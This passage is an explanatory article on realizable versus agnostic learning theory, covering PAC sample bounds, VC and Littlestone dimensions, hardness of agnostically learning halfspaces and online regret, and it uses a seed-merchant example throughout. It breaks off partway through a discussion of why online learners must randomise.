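# Realizable and agnostic learning, and why the agnostic theory is thin for reinforcement learning and long-term forecasting

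## What does it mean to assume that the truth is among the hypotheses?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that proves guarantees about how well a learning procedure will do and how much data it needs. Each guarantee is relative to a hypothesis class, which is the set of predictors, models or policies that the learner chooses from or is judged against. A guarantee is *realizable* if it assumes that some member of the class describes the world exactly. An *agnostic* result drops that assumption and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best member of the class, which may itself be poor.

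The realizability assumption makes proofs easier, but it is rarely true. Models of weather, markets or language leave things out, as the people who fit them know. So it matters a lot how much of a guarantee still holds when the assumption is false.

### A threshold rule that cannot fit

Suppose a seed merchant wants to predict from soil temperature whether a seed will germinate. Soil temperatures in the region are spread evenly between 0 and 40 degrees. The merchant considers only threshold rules, which predict germination at or above some temperature $t$. The hypothesis class, written $\mathcal{F}$, contains one rule for each $t$ from 0 to 40. The seeds actually germinate between 10 and 36 degrees, and heat kills them above that. No threshold rule matches this pattern, because any rule that predicts germination between 10 and 36 degrees also predicts it above 36.

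To rank rules that are all wrong, the merchant needs a loss function $\ell$, which assigns a number to each pair of prediction and outcome. The simplest is 0–1 loss: 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one. The risk of a rule $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example, an input $x$ with its outcome $y$, from the distribution $D$ that generates the data:

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

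Under 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate. The threshold at 10 degrees misclassifies only seeds above 36 degrees, which is four degrees of the forty-degree range, so its risk is 0.10. A threshold at 0 has risk 0.35, one at 40 has risk 0.65, and no threshold has risk below 0.10.

The merchant does not know $D$, though, and has only the results of some trial sowings. The sample may be unrepresentative, for example if every trial was in cold soil. Even a representative sample has gaps, and with no trial between 9 and 11 degrees, nobody can place the threshold exactly. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning allows for both problems. A confidence parameter $\delta$ bounds the probability of an unrepresentative sample, and an accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ bounds the error that remains when the sample is representative.

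Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, introduced this kind of guarantee for Boolean formulas, using one parameter $h$ to set both the confidence and the error. The algorithm had to succeed with probability at least $1-1/h$, and the formula it produced could miss at most a fraction $1/h$ of the positive examples. (He remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.) His definition allows any distribution over examples, but it restricts the target to programs $f$ in the class under study, which is the realizability assumption.

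### The two goals

Let $\hat f$ be the rule that the learner outputs after seeing $m$ independent examples. The realizable goal is that, for every distribution $D$ with $\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L(f)=0$,

$$\Pr\bigl(L(\hat f)\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The agnostic goal is that, for every distribution $D$ whatsoever,

$$\Pr\Bigl(L(\hat f)\le\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L(f)+\varepsilon\Bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

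In each case, the probability is over the draw of the sample. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states the agnostic goal in this form for general loss functions, so the goal covers squared error in regression as well as classification error.

The order of the quantifiers matters here. The number of examples $m$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the class, but one number has to serve for all the distributions that the goal covers, since the learner cannot tell which of them it faces. The smallest such number is the sample complexity. (*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) studies a looser notion, in which the constants in the learning rate may differ from one distribution to another.)

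If the best member of the class has zero risk, the agnostic inequality becomes the realizable one, so an algorithm that meets the agnostic goal also meets the realizable goal. The reverse is not true, as the merchant's seeds show. Suppose a learner eliminates every threshold that some example contradicts, then outputs any threshold that remains. This is sensible in the realizable case, because the true threshold always remains. But a seed that germinates at 12 degrees eliminates all thresholds above 12, and a seed that dies at 38 eliminates all thresholds up to 38. These two accurate observations leave no thresholds to choose from, and the realizable guarantee doesn't cover what the learner should do next. The obvious fix is to output the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, a method called empirical risk minimization.

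The agnostic guarantee bounds the learner's error only relative to that of the best hypothesis in the class. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner may err on up to 11% of seeds if the best threshold errs on 10%, and on up to 41% if the best threshold errs on 40%. No stronger guarantee is available at this level of generality, weak as this one may look. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) points out that with no assumed relation between inputs and labels, a nontrivial success rate is generally out of reach, since the labels might be coin flips.

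Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit a 1992 paper by David Haussler with formalizing agnostic PAC learning, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces the first general bounds of this type to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1974. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie explain the word "agnostic" in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994). Its root means "not known", and they chose it because the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple or succinct explanation.

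Kearns and colleagues also separated two roles that a hypothesis class can play. The learner picks its output from one class and is judged against the best rule in a second, "touchstone" class, which the first usually contains. The merchant could output a rule with two cut-offs and still succeed by doing about as well as the best single threshold. Haussler had studied how much data learning takes, and Kearns and colleagues turned to computing time, where their results were discouraging even for simple logical conjunctions. They deliberately kept the assumption that the examples are statistically independent, and called removing it a worthwhile direction for other research. The original sense of "agnostic" therefore covers only the target, not how the data arrive.

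### What more data can fix

The risk of the learner's rule splits into two parts:

$$L(\hat f)=\underbrace{\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L(f)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}L(f)}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

If the merchant chooses a threshold of 12 degrees, the rule errs on seeds between 10 and 12 degrees and on those above 36, for a total risk of 0.15. Of this, 0.10 is approximation error, which more sowings cannot reduce. The remaining 0.05 is estimation error, which shrinks as trials fill the gap around 10 degrees. A realizable guarantee assumes that the approximation error is zero. An agnostic guarantee bounds the estimation error but not the approximation error, which depends on the choice of class.

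The bigger class of rules with two cut-offs would bring the merchant's approximation error to zero. But a bigger class generally needs more data to reach the same estimation error, and it cannot always eliminate approximation error. If two seeds at 20 degrees can have different outcomes, no function of temperature can be exactly right. The best possible predictor names the likelier outcome at each temperature, and no class can have an approximation error lower than that predictor's error.

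Under misspecification, when no member of the class is exactly right, the best rule in the class depends on where the inputs fall, which the error split does not show. Suppose a heat wave holds the soil between 34 and 40 degrees. The threshold at 10, which was the best rule before, is now wrong two times in three, while the rule that almost never predicts germination is wrong only one time in three. The true rule, with its two cut-offs, would have been best in both seasons. A learner can hope to carry what it has learned to a new distribution of inputs if its class contains the truth, but otherwise it has found at most the best compromise for the inputs it saw.

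Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) make about the same distinction. For regression with a well-specified class (their synonym for realizable), a classical argument shows that empirical risk minimization still converges on the right answer when the inputs shift, if the shift is suitably mild. They describe this argument as depending on the class being well-specified, and the theory of misspecification as rather complete when the inputs do not shift.

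### Regret

PAC learning presupposes a fixed distribution and a training phase that ends. In online learning there is neither. In each of $T$ rounds the learner sees an input $x_t$, makes a prediction $\hat y_t$, then sees the outcome $y_t$ and suffers a loss. With no distribution there is no risk to minimize, so theorists measure regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of the class in hindsight:

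$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f(x_t),y_t).$$

If the merchant makes 31 mistakes in 200 rounds and the best fixed threshold would have made 20, the regret is 11. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average excess loss per round goes to zero. Regret can be negative because the learner, unlike the competitor, may switch rules between rounds.

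Regret is an agnostic notion because it is defined whether or not any rule in the class is right. Realizability is the special case in which some rule in the class makes no mistakes, and regret then equals the learner's number of mistakes.

### When actions change what comes next

The merchant's prediction does not affect whether a seed germinates, but in reinforcement learning the learner's actions affect what it sees next. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Li, 2025), gives a convenient account of it.

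An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. The first state $x_1$ comes from a fixed starting distribution. At step $h$ the learner takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h$, and the process moves to a new state $x_{h+1}$. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. For example, if the merchant runs a greenhouse for 30 days, then $H=30$, the state is the morning's reading of temperature and moisture, and the actions are to heat, to water or to do nothing. The reward, received on the last day, is the share of seeds that germinated. In forecasting, "horizon" also means the number of steps between a forecast and its outcome, or in a sequence that a model generates.

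A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from states, possibly at random. Its value is the total reward it collects on average,

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h\Bigr),$$

where the expectation is over episodes in which $\pi$ makes all the choices. Li scales rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1. One can also start the count partway through: $Q^{\pi}_h(x,a)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ onward if the learner takes action $a$ in state $x$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ makes this quantity as large as possible for every state and action at once.

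The hypothesis class is now a policy class $\Pi$, for instance all the rules of the form "heat if the reading is below $t$". With probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner must output a policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$V^{\hat\pi}\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{\pi}-\varepsilon .$$

Policy realizability is the assumption that $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. If the best way to run the greenhouse involves watering but every policy in $\Pi$ only heats, the learner has to do nearly as well as the best heating policy. Li notes that ordinary classification is the simplest case of this goal, with two actions, a horizon of 1 and a reward of 0 or 1. The formula is therefore the same as in classification, with reward in place of loss. Unlike in classification, however, each policy produces its own distribution of states, so a policy that heats every morning yields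 little information about a cold greenhouse.

Much of the theory gives the learner a class of environment models or value functions, rather than policies, and assumes that the class contains the true one. Assuming that the class contains the correct model is stronger than assuming policy realizability, because anyone with the correct model can in principle compute an optimal policy from it. Li therefore describes agnostic policy learning as the weakest form of function approximation, meaning the one that assumes the least.

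### Kosoy's claim about the state of the theory

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, described the same two settings in a comment on an online forum. She wrote that theorists understand the agnostic setting well for offline learning, where the learner works from a fixed batch of data, and for some kinds of online learning, but poorly in more general situations. She knew of only one agnostic result for long-term forecasting, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi in 2009, and thought it might rely on too strong an assumption of ergodicity (roughly, that one long history shows every kind of event in its typical proportion). She knew of no agnostic result for reinforcement learning.

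She made the comment when she still called her own remedy, a compromise between the two settings, quasi-Bayesianism. By March 2021, when she was interviewed on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, she was calling it infra-Bayesianism, and her complaint was much the same. She said that virtually all theoretical research on reinforcement learning had focused on realizable cases, while the real world is more complex than any model could capture.

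Kosoy was reporting what she knew of, and a single suitable theorem would overturn the part of her comment about reinforcement learning. Which theorems are suitable depends on what the class contains. Her comment allows the agnostic learner to seek either the best available approximation of the environment or the best reward that some set of policies can achieve.

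## How much more data does the agnostic setting need when examples are independent?

Kosoy counted learning from a fixed batch of data among the settings that theorists understand well. If the examples in the batch are independent, theorists know, up to a constant factor, how many more are needed without realizability. For yes-or-no predictions, the same hypothesis classes remain learnable, but the number of examples grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Learning can also go from computationally easy to intractable.

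### A class of a thousand rules

Suppose the seed merchant considers only $N=1000$ thresholds, and suppose for now that one of them is exactly right. Call a threshold bad if its risk exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad threshold predicts each fresh example correctly with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it gets through $m$ independent examples without a mistake with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\ \le\ e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

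At most $N$ thresholds are bad, and the probability that any of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$. (This step is called the union bound.) The sum is at most $\delta$ once

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the examples therefore rule out every bad threshold, and the merchant can output any threshold that remains. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 990 examples.

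Without realizability, every threshold may make mistakes, and the merchant has to estimate how often. Write $L_S(f)$ for the empirical risk of $f$, the share of the sample that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expectation. For one fixed rule it gives

$$\Pr\bigl(|L_S(f)-L(f)|>t\bigr)\ \le\ 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

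By the union bound, the probability that any of the $N$ estimates is off by more than $t$ is at most $2Ne^{-2mt^2}$. Setting $t=\varepsilon/2$ and requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Empirical risk minimization now works. If $\hat f$ is the rule it outputs and $f^*$ is the best rule in the class, then

$$L(\hat f)\ \le\ L_S(\hat f)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\ \le\ L_S(f^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\ \le\ L(f^*)+\varepsilon .$$

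The first and last steps hold because the estimates are accurate, and the middle step holds because no rule has a lower empirical risk than $\hat f$.

With the same $N$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the agnostic formula gives about 212,000 examples, more than 200 times as many. *Understanding Machine Learning* contains both proofs. Krishnamurthy (2017) also rearranges the agnostic formula in the course notes *Lecture 3* to show that, after $m$ examples, empirical risk minimization has an error rate within $\sqrt{2\ln(2N/\delta)/m}$ of the best rule's. For 990 examples, this bound is 0.146, so a merchant who has sown 990 seeds and no longer assumes that any threshold is exactly right can guarantee only an error rate within about 15 percentage points of the best threshold's.

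The size of the class matters much less than the accuracy, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size. With a million thresholds instead of a thousand, the two figures rise to only about 1,700 and 350,000.

### Why noise forces the square

Both formulas are upper bounds, and a sharper analysis might lower the 212,000, but it could not remove the square. Suppose that temperature makes no difference and that every seed germinates with the same probability, either 0.505 or 0.495, but the merchant doesn't know which. The class has two rules, "always" and "never". One has risk 0.495 and the other 0.505, so a learner whose risk must be less than 0.01 above the best rule's has to find out which rule is better.

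The only evidence is the share of seeds that germinate. After $m$ sowings, that share has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which must be well below 0.005 before the merchant can trust the share. Being right 95% of the time takes about 27,000 sowings. Halving the gap between the rules would quadruple that number.

If two rules disagree on 1% of inputs and one of them is known to be exactly right, a single seed on which they disagree shows which one it is. Sowing 300 seeds gives a 95% chance of including at least one such seed. In general, if the rules disagree with probability $\varepsilon$, the realizable learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ examples to see a disagreement. With noise, the learner has to detect a difference of size $\varepsilon$ between the rules' error rates. Estimates of that difference from $m$ examples fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt m$, so the learner needs about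 $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

The merchant's original class had a threshold for every temperature from 0 to 40, so $N$ was infinite and neither formula gives a finite answer. One workaround is to count only the thresholds a computer can store in 64 bits, of which there are at most $2^{64}$. That gives about 960,000 examples in the agnostic case, but the answer depends on the computer's number format, which is unrelated to the seeds.

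A better approach is to count two rules as different only if they make different predictions on the data. On $m$ distinct temperatures, thresholds can produce only $m+1$ different sequences of predictions, since moving a threshold changes no prediction until it passes one of the temperatures. Unrestricted rules could produce all $2^m$ sequences.

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members produce every possible labelling of that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, written $d$, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single temperature either way, but no threshold predicts germination at the colder of two temperatures and failure at the warmer. Rules with two cut-offs have dimension 2, and rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4. In these cases the dimension equals the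 number of adjustable parameters, which is common for simple classes but not true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of sine waves whose only parameter is the frequency and whose VC dimension is infinite.

A class with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned even in the realizable setting. For any sample size $m$, such a class shatters some set of $2m$ inputs. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from that set. A sample of $m$ examples leaves at least half of the set unseen, and for every labelling of the unseen inputs, some member of the class fits both that labelling and the sample. The sample therefore gives no information about the unseen labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for every learner, some member of the class labels the inputs so that the learner's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

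If $d$ is finite, Sauer's lemma bounds the number of labellings the class can produce on $m$ inputs by $(em/d)^d$ once $m$ exceeds $d+1$. This is polynomial in $m$, so its logarithm grows far more slowly than $m$. With some extra work, this polynomial can replace $N$ in the union bound.

The upshot is a theorem that the textbook calls fundamental. For binary classification under 0–1 loss, a class is learnable in the realizable setting exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and it is learnable in the agnostic setting under exactly the same condition. The sample complexities, up to constant factors, are

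$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \ \text{(realizable)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \ \text{(agnostic)}.$$

According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, a 1994 argument by Michel Talagrand shows that empirical risk minimization achieves the agnostic rate. But it can fall short of the optimal realizable rate by a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. That gap remained until 2016, when Steve Hanneke found a learner that closes it. Li calls the theory for supervised learning more or less complete, but it depends on independent examples. For data in an arbitrary order, the relevant measure is a stricter one called the Littlestone dimension.

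### One example scores every rule

The agnostic proof relies on uniform convergence. A class has this property if there is a sample size, the same for every distribution, at which the empirical risks of all rules in the class are simultaneously close to their true risks with high probability. The guarantee must cover all the rules at once because the learner picks its rule after seeing the data and might pick one whose empirical risk is low only by chance.

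Uniform convergence is practical because the merchant can use every sowing to test every threshold. If a seed at 20 degrees germinates, that counts in favour of each threshold up to 20 and against each threshold above it, whichever one the merchant was using that day. The 212,000 examples are therefore enough for all thousand thresholds together. If each sowing could test only one threshold, the same method would need 212,000 for each, or 212 million in all. The merchant can reuse the sowings this way because the predictions don't affect whether a seed germinates.

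### Between the two rates

The coin-flip example shows the agnostic setting at its worst, since the best rule there is wrong almost half the time. A rule that is wrong with probability $p$ has a loss with variance $p(1-p)$, so the risk of a rule that is nearly always right is much easier to estimate. We would therefore expect the amount of extra data needed to depend on $L^*$, the risk of the best rule in the class.

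It does, and theorists now know how. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose risk exceeds $L^*$ by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

No learner can do better than this by more than a constant factor, by a lower bound that goes back to Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi in the 1990s. Solving for $m$, the number of examples is of the order of

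$$\bigl(d+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{L^*}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

so the surcharge for the agnostic setting is a factor of roughly $1+L^*/\varepsilon$. The merchant's best threshold has a risk of 0.10, which at $\varepsilon=0.01$ makes the surcharge about 11 instead of 100. If the best threshold erred on only 1% of seeds, the surcharge would be about 2. A class that is almost right costs almost nothing extra, unless the learner wants an accuracy much finer than the error of its best rule.

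The theorem establishes the rate, but its constant is in the hundreds of millions, which is too large for planning an experiment. The optimal learner may output a rule from outside the class, so it is not empirical risk minimization. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) had already shown that any method which always outputs a member of the class, including empirical risk minimization, falls short of the optimum by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/L^*)}$ in some cases.

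The argument for the square used coin flips, but the merchant's seeds involve no chance. The only trouble is that no threshold fits them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* deals with this case, misspecification without noise. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. Two thresholds on a continuous scale disagree on infinitely many temperatures, so the diameter is infinite. For classes of infinite diameter, Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner proved in 2014 that the number of examples needed still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, because a fixed pattern can be so irregular that it behaves like noise for every rule in the class.

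If the diameter is a finite number $K$, the learner can do better by repeating the outcomes it has seen and using empirical risk minimization for the rest. The sample size then grows like $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $d$ and $\delta$. For example, suppose the merchant's thermometer shows only whole degrees, and seeds at the same reading always have the same outcome. Two thresholds can then disagree on at most 40 readings, so the sample size grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

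### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

Uniform convergence can be used to prove that the two settings agree on which classes are learnable, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai found a class that is learnable without it if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the class contains the rule that labels every point "yes", along with every rule that labels some finite set of points "yes" and all others "no". In the realizable setting, one example is enough. If its label is "yes", the learner outputs "always yes". If its label is "no", the learner outputs "always no", which is wrong on at most finitely many points and so has zero risk. Uniform convergence fails for this class because, when the true rule is "always yes", the rule that labels only the sampled points "yes" fits any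 sample perfectly, however large, but is wrong everywhere else.

Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, found a reduction that covers this class as well as the ordinary ones. It takes any learner that works in the realizable setting and makes an agnostic learner out of it, in three steps:

1. Draw a sample of inputs without their labels, and a separate sample with labels.
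2. Label the first sample in every way that some member of the class would label it, and run the realizable learner on each labelled version.
3. Of all the rules that come out, return the one with the fewest mistakes on the second sample.

The merchant might record 50 soil temperatures without sowing anything. Thresholds can label them in 51 ways, so the realizable learner produces at most 51 candidate rules. The merchant then sows seeds to choose among these rules.

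This works even though most of the labels in the second step are fictional, because one of the 51 labellings is the one that the best threshold, $f^*$, would have produced. On that labelling $f^*$ makes no errors, as the realizable learner requires, so with high probability the learner returns a rule that agrees with $f^*$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of inputs. That rule has risk at most $L(f^*)+\varepsilon/2$. The merchant does not know which candidate it is, but there are finitely many, so the finite-class bound is enough to pick one that is nearly as good.

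If the realizable learner needs $n$ examples to reach accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ with confidence $\delta/2$, the reduction uses $n$ unlabelled inputs and on the order of $(n+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ labelled ones. For a class of finite VC dimension, Hopkins and colleagues recover the usual agnostic bound up to a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The argument does not assume that the original class has uniform convergence, so it extends, with modifications, to settings where the older proofs fail, such as learning with partial concept classes, whose rules may be undefined on some inputs. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, has since found the optimal agnostic rate for these classes.

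The second step can take far too long. Fifty-one runs are manageable, but rules that draw a flat boundary through a space of 100 measurements can label 10,000 typical points in more than $10^{240}$ ways, and each labeling needs its own run. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025), which adapts the reduction to combine many weak rules into a strong one, notes that this step takes exponential time. Hopkins and colleagues argue that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable, because a fast general reduction would yield fast learners for problems that computer scientists believe have none.

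### When the data suffice but the computer does not

Halfspaces, the class just mentioned, are the standard example. A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each of $d$ measurements by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a cut-off. (The class has VC dimension $d+1$, but for the rest of this section $d$ is the number of measurements, not the VC dimension.) If some halfspace fits the data perfectly, linear programming can find one in polynomial time, because each example puts a linear inequality on the weights. If no halfspace fits, the inequalities cannot all be satisfied, and the learner has to choose which ones to violate.

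That problem is NP-hard if the learner must output a halfspace, and allowing it to output any rule does not appear to help. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the best halfspace has an error rate that shrinks towards zero as the number of measurements grows. The proof assumes that there is no fast way to approximate the shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption, whose two versions are called SIVP and gapSVP. Amit Daniely had earlier reached the same conclusion from a conjecture about random logic puzzles, a variant of Feige's random 3SAT hypothesis. Tiegel's assumption is better understood, and it concerns the hardest lattices instead of typical ones.

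In the construction, the difficulty comes from a secret direction in space. The "yes" points lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to it, and the "no" points lie in layers halfway between. Anyone who knows the direction can separate the two groups with a polynomial in the position along it, and a polynomial is a halfspace once the list of measurements includes all their products up to some degree. Without the direction, the points look like a Gaussian cloud with coin-flip labels. Nothing beats guessing on labels that really are coin flips, so a learner that beat guessing on the layered points could distinguish the two cases. That would amount to solving the lattice problem.

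So there may be plenty of data to identify a good halfspace but no feasible way to find it. All the known workarounds require some compromise.

One approach is to assume that the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, while the labels remain arbitrary. Adam Kalai and colleagues showed in 2008 that a learner can then fit a polynomial to the labels and predict with its sign, in time $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. For a fixed accuracy, this is polynomial in the number of measurements $d$, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exponent is on the order of 100. The learner also outputs a polynomial rather than a halfspace. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives an algorithm that outputs a halfspace in close to the same time.

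Much faster algorithms are unlikely to exist. Assuming that Learning With Errors is hard, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) proved a nearly matching lower bound on running time in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*. Learning With Errors is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from linear equations that hold only approximately, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The 2023 construction needed halfspaces with an adjustable cut-off. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the result to the simpler class of halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin.

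A learner can also settle for less accuracy. When inputs are Gaussian or follow certain more general distributions, polynomial-time algorithms reach a risk of $C\cdot L^*+\varepsilon$ for some constant $C$. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) calls this semi-agnostic learning. The guarantee is useful only when the best halfspace has very low error. If $C$ were 10, a best error of 1% would give a bound of about 10%, but a best error of 5% would give a bound of about 50%, which random guessing can match.

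All of these algorithms depend on an assumption about the inputs that may be false, and in the agnostic setting it is hard to tell when they have failed. In the realizable setting, the merchant can check the output on fresh seeds, and an error rate near zero means success. But as *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) points out, an agnostic learner doesn't know in advance how well the best rule does. An error rate of 30% could mean that the algorithm failed, or that it worked and even the best rule in the class has a high error rate.

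Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a remedy in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), now known as testable learning. They pair the learner with a tester that looks at the data first. If the tester rejects the data, the merchant gets no rule. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester must accept with probability at least 3/4. If it accepts some other distribution with probability at least 1/4, the learner must succeed on that distribution too. The tester only has to check properties that the learner's proof uses, for example that certain averages agree with their Gaussian values. It does not have to establish that the inputs are Gaussian, which *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes is impossible for arbitrary distributions. For halfspaces, the early versions needed about $d^{1/\varepsilon^4}$ examples, while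 the untested algorithm needs about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$.

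## What if the data arrive in an arbitrary order?

Every bound for independent examples compares a sample with the single distribution that produced it. But the merchant's examples may not share one distribution, because the merchant sows in cold soil in March and hot soil in July, and a rival might tamper with the seed. Online learning guarantees must hold for every sequence of examples, even one an adversary designed to make the learner fail. Such guarantees exist in both the realizable and agnostic settings, though for fewer hypothesis classes than in batch learning.

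The merchant now predicts one seed at a time and sees each outcome before making the next prediction. Early mistakes count as much as late ones. Because we assume no relationship between one round and the next, a bound can limit how many mistakes the merchant makes but not when they happen.

### Halving

Suppose that one of the merchant's 1000 thresholds is right every time. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the thresholds that no outcome has contradicted, and predicts whatever most of them predict. If the majority is wrong, at least half of the list goes. The correct threshold never leaves the list, so after $M$ mistakes

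$$1\ \le\ \frac{N}{2^M},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M\le\log_2 N .$$

For $N=1000$ this allows 9 mistakes, since $2^{10}$ is already 1024. The limit is the same for ten thousand rounds or ten million.

### The mistake tree

If the class has a threshold for every real temperature, $\log_2 N$ is infinite. VC dimension solved this problem for independent examples, but it doesn't help here. An adversary can ask about 20 degrees and declare whichever outcome the merchant did not predict. If the seed "germinated", the threshold is at most 20, and the adversary asks about 10 next. If it "failed", the adversary asks about 30. Each answer halves the interval of possible thresholds but never empties it, so the adversary can make the merchant wrong in every round while some threshold still fits the whole record. No learner can limit its mistakes on this class, even though its VC dimension is 1.

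The adversary's questions form a tree. Each node holds an input, and its two branches are the two possible outcomes. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class matches every outcome along that path. The Littlestone dimension, written $d$ in this section, is the depth of the deepest full tree that the class shatters. (Nick Littlestone introduced the idea in 1988.) An adversary can walk down such a tree and contradict the learner at every node, so it can make any deterministic learner err $d$ times.

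Littlestone also found a learner, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, that never errs more often than that in the realizable case. It works like halving, but with a different measure of size. For each possible outcome, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the rules that would survive, and it predicts the outcome with the larger dimension. The two dimensions cannot both equal the current class's dimension $d$, because joining their shattered trees under the current input would then make a shattered tree of depth $d+1$. So each mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving class by at least 1.

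The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most $\log_2 N$. If the merchant's thermometer shows only whole degrees, there are 41 thresholds and $d=5$. Some infinite classes also have a small $d$, such as the class of all rules that predict germination at exactly one temperature and failure everywhere else. A learner that predicts failure until it first sees a seed germinate makes only one mistake, so $d=1$.

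Halfspaces include thresholds, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The usual remedy is to assume a margin. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) considers inputs of length at most 1 and a halfspace that classifies each of them correctly with a margin of at least $\mu$. The number of mistakes is then at most $1/\mu^2$, however many measurements each input has. For a margin of 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes.

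The merchant struggles because the temperatures aren't known in advance. If the adversary had to announce 10,000 temperatures at the start, thresholds could label them in only 10,001 ways, and halving over those labellings would make at most 13 mistakes. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) explains that, in general, when the inputs are known in advance, the mistake bound is on the order of the VC dimension times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

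### Why the learner has to toss coins

Without realizability, halving fails as elimination did in the batch setting, because a few accurate outcomes can remove every rule from the list. Lowering a rule's weight after each mistake, instead of removing it, avoids this problem, but no deterministic method is good enough, even for a class of two rules.

Thomas Cover gave the reason in 1965. Suppose the two rules are "always" and "never". An adversary who can work out each of the merchant's predictions in advance can make the opposite happen every time, so the merchant is wrong in all $T$ rounds. One of the two rules is right in at least half of the rounds, so the merchant's regret is at least $T/2$.

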